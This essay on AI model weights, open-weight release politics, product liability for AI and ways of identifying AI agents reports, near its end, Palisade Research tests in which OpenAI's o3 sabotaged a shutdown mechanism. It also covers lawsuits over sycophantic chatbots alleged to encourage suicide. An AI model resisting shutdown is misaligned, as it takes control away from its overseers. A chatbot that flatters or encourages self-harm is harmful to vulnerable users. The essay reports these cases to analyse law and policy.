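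The limit was necessary because a developer can't switch off a file on someone else's computer. The developer could add a program that checks for a shutdown signal, but anyone with the weights could run them without it. If the law had required developers to be able to stop every copy, it would have effectively banned open releases of these models. The Assembly committee's analysis assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

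The bill instead barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. A developer's safety plan also had to cover what other people might do by modifying the model. If someone stole the weights or an employee released them by accident, and this demonstrably increased the risk of such a harm, the developer had to report it to the state's attorney general.

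A year later, in its analysis of another AI bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took a less ambitious approach, proposing only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their own control.

### Protecting unreleased weights

Because a stolen copy can spread like a published one, a developer has to prevent the theft. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection even against highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and described five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

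Developers can limit who has access to the weights, encrypt them when they aren't in use, and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. The last measure relies on the file's size. In the earlier example, a server with 64 users produced about 2,560 tokens a second, which is about 10 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. If the developer capped the server's outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need about three years to send out a 1-terabyte file. The cap has to cover backups and maintenance connections too, and it doesn't protect against an employee who can turn it off.

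### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Kimi K3's release made these questions a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers over alleged distillation, and technology companies feared wider restrictions on open-weight models.

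Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft published the letter, dated 24 July, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it. According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), OpenAI and Google joined days after the letter first appeared, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued against a ban, saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly, while a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights would also give customers lower prices and more control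 over their data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where open weights may increase the risk because developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. But he thought banning American businesses from using open weights wouldn't reduce that risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

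Amodei proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that even China would have to take part for the tests to work. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

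Critics suspected a commercial motive. A few days before Amodei's reply, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. Masnick accused Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, of opposing a ban on such models while trying to outlaw what makes them good. He considers distillation a form of learning and predicts that restrictions would leave developers around the world building on Chinese models.

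Companies on both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

A compulsory test could favour closed models even if the same rules applied to everyone. The provider of a hosted model can pass partly by promising to monitor users and correct faults later, but the developer of an open model can't. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) denies that open systems are inherently less secure, and warns that rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that the industry campaign went too far if it meant to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

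The argument about defenders is strongest for software. If an attacker can use a model to find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's developer can use the same model to find it and send a fix to most users within days. Amodei's example is harder to answer, because even after a perfect vaccine has been designed, people still have to be vaccinated. This favours judging models by what they can do, and being most cautious about releasing those that could help cause harms that are slow to defend against.

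### When irrevocability protects the user

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening in June 2026 because of an order. A hospital running Kimi K3 on its own chips would still have had a working model after a similar order, because neither Moonshot AI nor a government could disable its copy remotely.

The withdrawal strengthened calls for AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes sovereignty in practice as a country's ability to make AI choices that serve its own interests. Countries can use foreign models and keep domestic alternatives, including modified open-weight models, in case the foreign supply stops. These alternatives may also deter a supplier from cutting them off. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected that much of the world would now be somewhat more likely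 to choose Chinese open-weight models over the leading American ones.

In April, the think tank CNAS called open release a dilemma for the United States. Open American models would let other countries adapt and audit the technology without depending on American servers, but the models' developers would have less commercial control and weaker safeguards. CNAS (2026) also noted that the need for safeguards grows as models improve. In October, its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examined what a decline in open releases would mean for AI sovereignty.

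A country that holds a model's weights is protected only for that version. It still needs chips and engineers, and a foreign developer may stop publishing new versions. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe will exchange one dependency for another if it adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically. Lawfare compares the situation to Ethiopia's telephone network, which the country built with Chinese equipment and loans. Ethiopia needed years to regain some bargaining power, and did so by splitting a later contract between two Chinese suppliers.

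In one respect, a country that already runs an open-weight model is in a stronger position than Ethiopia was. If the developer raises its prices or a government forbids new exports, the country can keep using the version it has while it looks for a replacement. It could also keep using that version if the developer discovered a dangerous fault and asked everyone to stop.

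## Who pays when identical copies cause harm

Suppose a hospital ignores a request to stop using a faulty version of an open-weight model, and the model then recommends the wrong dose for a patient. The patient could sue the hospital, the company that built the dosing program, the firm that fine-tuned the model for medical use, or the developer that trained it. If a hundred other hospitals run the same version, many more patients may have the same complaint.

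People describe liability as "spread" in two senses. In the first, one defect injures many people, and a single company may owe money to all of them. If each person lost only $30, few would bother to sue, and the company might pay almost nothing for a fault that cost the public millions. In the second, several parties contribute to one injury, so a court has to divide the damages among them, and each party has a reason to blame the others.

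In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver's Tesla had been on Autopilot while he reached for a dropped phone. Under Florida law, Tesla owed only its share of the $129 million in compensation, about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and can far exceed the victim's loss.

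### Manufacturing defects and design defects

Product liability is a manufacturer's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, like one cracked bottle in a batch of good ones. It has a design defect if it matches the design but the design is unsafe, as when the glass in every bottle is too thin. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger.

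American courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Design defects are usually harder to prove. As Dean Ball explains in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an influential 1998 guide for judges moved design cases towards weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to asking whether the company took reasonable care (the test for negligence). Under that guide, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some states are more favorable to victims. In California, a victim can also win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.

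Identical software rarely has a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its design. A car has such a defect if an update corrupts its copy of the file and makes it swerve, or if its camera is badly calibrated. But if 4,000 cars run the same file and all misread the same road sign, the fault is in the design. Plaintiffs tend to allege design defects. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, alleges design defects and failure to warn, but not a manufacturing defect.

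A plaintiff could still argue that some software faults are manufacturing defects. Waymo's engineers designed its cars to stop for school buses, but a later release made some of them drive on. The plaintiff could say that every copy of that release differed from what the engineers intended. This argument works best for ordinary code with a written specification. It is harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody specifies in advance what each weight should be.

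Plaintiffs may also struggle to propose an alternative design for a model, since retraining it to avoid one bad answer can change thousands of others. An update sometimes provides that alternative. For example, a person harmed by the flattering version of GPT-4o could point to the version OpenAI restored as a safer design that already existed.

A finding that the design is defective could affect every copy. American courts sometimes let new plaintiffs rely on an earlier finding against a manufacturer, so they don't have to prove the defect again. The manufacturer can't use an earlier victory against new plaintiffs, because they had no chance to argue that case. A developer could therefore win nine trials, lose the tenth and face thousands of people who want to rely on that loss. Judges can refuse this when earlier verdicts conflict, but the risk still gives developers a good reason to settle.

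### Judging a fleet as one driver

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 that courts treat the software in a fleet of driverless cars as a single driver. Because the same program controls every car, he argues that courts should judge its design on the whole fleet's record, regardless of the circumstances of a particular crash. Under this approach, according to NYU Law's summary, a manufacturer might avoid liability if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

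Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and the fleet injures 45. The fleet passes the test, so none of the 45 could win by claiming the driving program was badly designed. The manufacturer would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which Geistfeld suggests it could do by publishing the annual cost of insuring the car. It would also remain liable for broken hardware, programming errors and some hacking, and for a design that protects passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

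The proposal makes sense because a driving program has to work in every situation it meets. A program that braked harder might have saved one pedestrian but caused ten rear-end collisions elsewhere. A jury that hears only about the pedestrian could punish the company for making the better choice.

However, a good average can hide a fault that would be easy to fix. If five of the 45 injuries happened because the cars failed to stop for school buses, and a cheap update would have prevented them, it is hard to see why the good average should excuse the company. The law doesn't excuse a human driver who runs a red light after 30 years without an accident. Geistfeld could reply that the protection doesn't cover the school-bus fault because it is a programming error, but then the company's liability would depend largely on where courts draw the line between an error and a design choice.

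The test also needs a lot of data. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is less than half of that, a manufacturer would need about 500 million miles without a single death. It can't drive that far before the first sale, so it would have to rely on data from simulations and less serious crashes. Each update changes the driving software slightly, and miles driven by earlier versions are useful evidence only if the new version behaves in much the same way.

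Even with enough data, the parties could argue about the comparison with human drivers. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while a robotaxi company chooses the streets and weather its cars drive in. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, discuss other obstacles, including hindsight bias, exaggerated claims of safety and manufacturers' secrecy. Secrecy would be a particular problem for Geistfeld's test because the manufacturer holds most of the fleet's data.

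A fleet that is twice as safe still injures people, and the manufacturer would pay some of them nothing. Accident insurance could compensate them instead. Brookings is optimistic that courts can adapt existing product liability law to autonomous vehicles, as they have to earlier technologies. This would give courts more scope to consider each crash individually.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

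In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a simple test of negligence. A person should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *p*, times the size of the loss, *L*. For software with *N* copies, the condition becomes

*B* < *N*·*p*·*L*.

Suppose a fix costs $1 million regardless of the number of copies, and each copy without it has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10 per copy, so the fix is worth its cost if there are more than 100,000 copies.

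| Copies | Expected loss without the fix | Is a $1 million fix worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 100,000 | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 1 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 10 million | $100 million | Yes |

A software fix costs the same for any number of copies, so the more widely a developer distributes its model, the more care it should take. With physical precautions, the manufacturer usually has to pay for each unit. If a stronger bumper costs $50 per car and prevents an expected loss of $10 per car, it isn't worthwhile however many cars the manufacturer makes. Some software precautions also cost more as use grows, such as having a second model check every answer.

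For a hosted model, *N* should count users or conversations, not copies of the file. If the fix removes only half the risk, the threshold in the example doubles to 200,000 copies.

Developers of open-weight models need to estimate potential harm using the number of copies they expect, rather than the number at launch. A popular model like DeepSeek's R1 may pass 100,000 copies within days of release, and by then the developer no longer controls most of the copies that would need a fix if a flaw were found.

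### Why liability may not make developers careful enough

The formula compares the cost of a fix with the whole loss to society. A company that only wants to maximise profit compares that cost with what it expects to pay, which can be much less than the whole loss.

Some losses bring no compensation. American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. In other cases the victim can't prove the cause, because a patient who dies after bad advice from a chatbot, for example, might have died anyway. In the example above, suppose that courts award 60% of each loss on average, and that only one victim in four can prove the cause. The company then expects to pay $1.50 per copy instead of $10, so the fix saves it money only above about 667,000 copies. Between 100,000 and 667,000 copies, the fix would benefit society, but the company would have no financial reason to make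 it.

Courts could raise damages to account for the victims who never win. If one victim in four succeeds, each successful one would have to receive four times their loss. American punitive damages can have this effect, though juries rarely calculate them that way. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed going further for AI. When a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk of the catastrophe, because nobody could collect full damages after an actual one.

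A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so it expects to pay no more than $10 million a year. A fix that costs $20 million a year would be worth buying for society but not for the shareholders. If the same expected loss came as a hundred $1 million injuries every year, the developer could pay for all of them and would buy the fix. Faults shared by all copies therefore weaken the incentive to take care, even when the average loss stays the same. Compulsory insurance would help, but many insurers are already excluding AI.

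Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters. The costs are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them, and no one has good estimates of how likely the disasters are. Direct safety rules are probably more useful here, since a regulator can act before anyone has to pay.

Writing down the calculation can also backfire, because a developer could follow the formula exactly and still look callous in front of someone who was hurt. In the 1970s, jurors heard evidence that Ford had saved money by leaving known weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Marchant and Bazzi include companies' cost-benefit analyses among the problems for makers of autonomous vehicles.

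### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. It covers products that companies first supply or put into service from 9 December 2026, while products already on the market stay under the old rules. The original text excluded 9 December itself, but the European Union corrected this in May 2026.

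Under the directive, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, leaving the product liability directive as the main European law on no-fault compensation for harm from AI, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

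Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so hosted models are included. Information and bare source code don't count. The directive explicitly mentions AI systems but not model weights. A court would probably look at what a weights file does once a program runs it, though someone could argue that the file on its own is just data.

Under these rules, only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. They can't claim for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. If a faulty model wrongly rejects 50,000 loan applications, the applicants have to rely on other laws.

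### Updates and modified models

Under the old law, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. If an over-the-air update makes a robot dangerous, the manufacturer is liable even if the robot was safe when it left the factory. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, though generally not if the owner refused to install it.

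The directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates. The maker of a hosted model or a connected car clearly has that control. Moonshot AI's position is less clear, because it can publish a corrected version of Kimi K3 but can't install it on anyone's computer. The introduction to the directive says that liability for missing security updates shouldn't apply where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, which suggests that publishing the correction might be enough. Moonshot AI could still be liable for a defect that was in the weights from the start.

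A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and also creates or increases a danger. Fine-tuning a general model to recommend drug doses might qualify, while correcting its spelling almost certainly wouldn't.

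The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This is simple if somebody repaints a car and the brakes fail. It is harder with a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model and the weights aren't divided into labelled parts. The best evidence would be a test in which the original model makes the same mistake.

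The table shows how the directive would probably apply to some common arrangements, assuming the product is defective and the claim isn't excluded.

| Situation | Whom the injured person can claim from |
|---|---|
| A provider updates its hosted model and makes it dangerous | The provider |
| A robot maker builds a developer's defective model into its robots | Both companies |
| A firm substantially modifies a model and sells the new version | The firm, and possibly the original developer if its version had the same defect |
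| A company builds a free, non-commercial model into its product | The company, but not the model's authors |
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | The manufacturer, and its importer or authorised representative in the EU |
| A hospital only uses the software | The manufacturer; the hospital only under other laws |

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. A third party's actions don't reduce the amount, so a European bystander in a case like the Miami crash could claim full compensation from the carmaker if the car was defective. In Miami, the bystanders had to seek the other two-thirds of their compensation from the driver.

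### Proving a defect in a model

An injured person usually has no access to a model's weights, tests or training data. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim presents a plausible claim. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the company can still try to prove otherwise.

Another presumption helps claimants when a case is technically complex. Suppose a home robot knocks over its owner and, even after disclosure, nobody can explain why the model produced that movement. If proof would be excessively difficult, the owner needs to show only that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely. The European Union specifically mentions cases where victims would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

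Identical copies make later claims easier. According to the directive's introduction, courts should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Two robots with the same weights and the same type of body seem to belong to the same series. This is more debatable for a robot with a different gripper or a later version of the software.

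A company also has a defence if even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. AI developers will probably rely on this defence often, since nobody fully understands how large models work. But many faults are easy to find by testing, and people can find a fault without being able to explain it.

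### Free and open-source models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university group that publishes a small model for research would normally qualify. If a company then builds that model into a medical device, the company, not the university group, is liable for the model's defects.

Publishing weights for free doesn't automatically make a release non-commercial. Moonshot AI, for example, also sells access to its models. The directive describes open-source software as software that users can freely use, modify and redistribute, and the Kimi K3 licence may not qualify because of the conditions it sets for large businesses. Courts will have to decide whether the exclusion applies, but large developers shouldn't count on it.

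A European patient harmed by a product that contains Kimi K3 could claim compensation from the European company that built the product, and would not necessarily need to sue Moonshot AI in China. That company could then try to recover the money from Moonshot AI, but this may be difficult, so the company has a reason to test the model itself first.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 countries in August, and Wolf Theiss published an update on several of them in late November.

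Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote on product liability reform for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The governing coalition announced that week in a press release that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

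| Latest known position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Parliament has passed the law | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Not yet law in late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in August | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

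If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim against the state. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products supplied after 8 December.

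National laws will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed weaker wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make it easier for victims to use the presumption. Wolf Theiss reports that a group claim requires at least 50 consumers with similar claims in Austria and at least 10 in the Czech Republic.

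### Chatbot cases in the United States

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. The classification matters because a well-developed body of law applies to products (George Mason University, 2026, slides). If a chatbot is a service, a victim usually has to prove negligence.

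The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had encouraged him.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's claims for design defects and failure to warn to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product only where Garcia's complaints were about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) compares this with lawsuits over social media, in which plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling rather than other users' posts.

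The distinction between a product's design and its content is harder to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a matter of the app's design. But the same weights produce both a chatbot's personality and its words, so a complaint that it is too agreeable concerns both its design and what it says.

Garcia's case never went to trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several similar lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms were secret and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

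Lawyers disagree about how much the 2025 ruling decided. An article on Mondaq treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. That may understate what the judge wrote, but it was an early ruling by one trial court, and no appeal court reviewed it. The case also settled without a finding that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects long litigation over the remaining questions.

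Many of those questions are now before a court in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties. There are twelve lawsuits, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough testing of its "sycophantic design".

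Coordinating the cases works well when many copies share a fault, because one judge can deal with the evidence about the model's design for all the plaintiffs. But even if the court finds ChatGPT defective, each family still has to show that the defect caused its own loss, because every user had different conversations and a different medical history. More cases are arriving, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 16 October.

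Plaintiffs can win without a ruling that software is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court refused to extend product liability to social media, so the verdict rested on negligence.

OpenAI continues to argue that ChatGPT isn't a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. The second argument could succeed even if ChatGPT is a product, because the same facts may be available in a library.

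Congress could settle the matter with a federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. It would also make deployers liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough technical information. Neither bill had passed the Senate or the House by the end of 2025, and the chatbot cases have gone ahead mainly under state law.

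### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Under strict liability, developers would pay for the harm their models cause even if they had been careful. The main argument for this is that the developer can often prevent harm most cheaply. If 10,000 companies use a model with the same fault, the developer can fix it once, while each company would have to find it and work around it separately. The developer also knows the most about how the model was trained and can include the expected cost of accidents in its price.

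Strict liability would benefit victims because they wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory. It may also discourage a developer from releasing a model that remains very dangerous despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the developer could release that model and leave the victims with the losses.

The deployer decides what the model is used for. A florist and a hospital may use the same model, but a wrong answer usually does more harm in a hospital. Suppose that a developer has 990 florists as customers, each with an expected loss of $1 a year, and ten hospitals, each with an expected loss of $1,000. If the developer pays for all the harm and charges every customer equally, each pays about $11 a year for the risk, which is far too much for the florists and far too little for the hospitals. A hospital also saves almost nothing by having a nurse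 check the model's advice, because the savings are spread across all 1,000 customers.

Developers could charge hospitals more, but they may not know how customers use the model or, with open weights, who the customers are. A developer that had to pay for harm that strangers caused with its weights might stop publishing them, and smaller companies would lose a cheap alternative to hosted models.

Ball prefers to let developers and their customers divide foreseeable risks by contract. AI systems acting for each side could negotiate the terms, so a florist might get generous protection while a hospital accepted more of the risk itself. In return, developers would be shielded from lawsuits. Ball also considers a more conventional compromise, a safe harbour that protects developers from liability if they follow recognised best practices.

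A reader's reply to the essay identifies the main weakness of relying on contracts. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with the robot's developer. If the developer was careless but the law protects it, the pedestrian bears the cost of an accident they could not have prevented. Ball's contracts could include money for bystanders, but the two companies negotiating them have little reason to offer much unless the law requires it.

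It seems fairest to start with who could have prevented the harm. Developers should answer for faults present in every copy at release, and for updates they control. Deployers should answer for choosing an unsuitable model, removing its safeguards or failing to supervise it. Where both contributed, under the European approach the victim is paid first and the developer and deployer divide the cost afterwards, so the victim does not have to work out their shares. This is harder on a small deployer, which may have to pay both shares if the developer is bankrupt or abroad.

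Deployers may also be liable for what AI agents do on their behalf. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongful acts at work, and some scholars want to apply this rule to AI agents. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the rule works only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and AI agents currently have none. O'Keefe proposes giving them duties without necessarily giving them rights. Courts could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law, but that is difficult when an agent does something no person could, such as negotiating with hundreds of customers at once. A victim can already sue the deployer for its own carelessness, such as giving an untested agent unlimited access to a bank account.

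## Identifying which copy acted, and for whom

Liability rules are little use to a victim who can't tell whose software caused the harm. A delivery robot that hits someone is a physical machine that can be traced to an owner, but an AI agent that does damage over a network may leave only a log entry from an instance that stopped running minutes later.

### Why serial numbers don't work for software

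Legal identification usually concerns a single physical object or person. Every modern car has a unique 17-character identification number, and a person has one body with one set of fingerprints. Investigators can use a weights file's SHA-256 hash to identify which version of a model they have found, but not which copy, because all exact copies have the same hash.

It is hard to say what counts as one instance of an AI agent. Someone who duplicates an agent can copy only its weights, or can include its instructions or the whole conversation so far. Two instances that start out identical diverge once they receive different inputs, and they can later combine information in a shared memory. Developers can also average the weights of two models to make a third. If an agent runs for a year, its operator may replace its model, instructions and memory one after another, and there is no rule for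 when it becomes a different agent.

### Seventeen copies and one crime

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. An imaginary assistant, "Claude 6.1-Agent", offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and its user taps "yes". The assistant starts seventeen instances of itself, which may all use one weights file. Some of them consult a network-analysis service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small Qwen models examines nearby access points and exchanges data with MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work, which takes 20 minutes.

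Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using a defence contractor's access point, which one of the AI systems logged into with a default password. A log shows that something identified as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen instances stopped months ago.

The number of suspects depends on whether investigators count instances, systems or principals, the people or companies that agents act for. Suppose there were 18 instances of Claude, including the original, 4 of GPT-7, 20 of Qwen, and one each of Alexa and MeshBoost. Investigators would have 44 suspects if they counted instances, but only five if they counted systems.

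| Count by | Number | Evidence needed | Who bears a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 to 5 models | Which model produced the command | Every user of that model |
| Instance | 44 | Each instance's inputs and outputs | An instance that has probably stopped running |
| Task | 1 or 2 | Which instance delegated what to which | Every instance that worked on the job |
| Human principal | 3 or more | A link from the act to a customer or company | A person or company that can pay |

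Counting AI systems by their weights points to Anthropic, because its model's name is in the log. But any program can send that name. Even if Claude's weights did produce the command, withdrawing the model would hurt millions of customers who had nothing to do with it. Counting by weights makes more sense when the weights are faulty, because every instance then has the same fault.

Counting by instance is the most precise method, because a single instance sent the command. Investigators could see what that instance had been told to do if its host kept a full record, but they may never find out otherwise.

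Counting by task resembles the law of conspiracy, under which members of a criminal plan can be held liable for one another's acts. It could include an instance that only measured download speeds. The same line in the log could also fit two different situations. In one, a criminal uses GPT-7 to start fifteen Qwen instances, which set a trap for an innocent Claude instance. In the other, nobody means any harm, and a Claude instance assumes that the access point is open to the public.

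Counting copies by the principal they act for identifies someone a court can deal with, but that person may not be guilty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without permission, and the user only tapped "yes", so no human may have intended the unlawful entry. The contractor could still sue for negligence if it could work out who had been careless.

### Thin identity: finding the human

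Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean tying each act by an AI to a human principal. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are.

Identification is difficult partly because people will hide. Starting another instance is, in the paper's words, "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity. Even careful users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because any agent might get them sued. Licensing also depends on thin identity, because a patient can't check that a medical agent comes from a licensed provider without a reliable link between them.

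Some scholars think the law needs nothing more. The paper quotes Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries.

### Thick identity: telling the agents apart

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to be able to act directly on AI agents as well as on their principals, because a principal may be bankrupt or abroad, and no principal can check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having an agent. They give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may hold Walmart responsible if it was at fault, but it also punishes the employee, who could easily have prevented the deaths.

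Penalizing AI systems directly requires "thick identity", which means dividing them into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that did the harm. The proposal assumes only that an agent pursuing a goal will change its plan when the plan becomes a worse way to reach that goal, as coding agents already do when a tool is missing or a computer is slow. It doesn't assume that agents are conscious. The three scholars built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is modest evidence, because an agent in the middle of a long job may not have information about the penalty available.

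They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the law must draw the boundaries between agents correctly. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is still useless, because Anna will gladly confess while Betty carries on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

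The goals of seventeen instances of Claude determine which case fits them, but nobody can read those goals directly from the weights. Tests by Palisade Research in 2025 provide a little evidence. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers warned that the computer held the model's only copy, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound more serious, which could explain the result by itself.

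### Why deleting one instance punishes little

Most instances end when a conversation does, so deletion is normal for them. Deleting one instance also makes little difference to a goal that several share. If the 18 Claude instances all work towards the same result and each has an independent 30% chance of achieving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.84%. With one instance deleted, that chance is 99.77%, and the operator can start a replacement within seconds. Losing one matters even less if the instances all try similar things.

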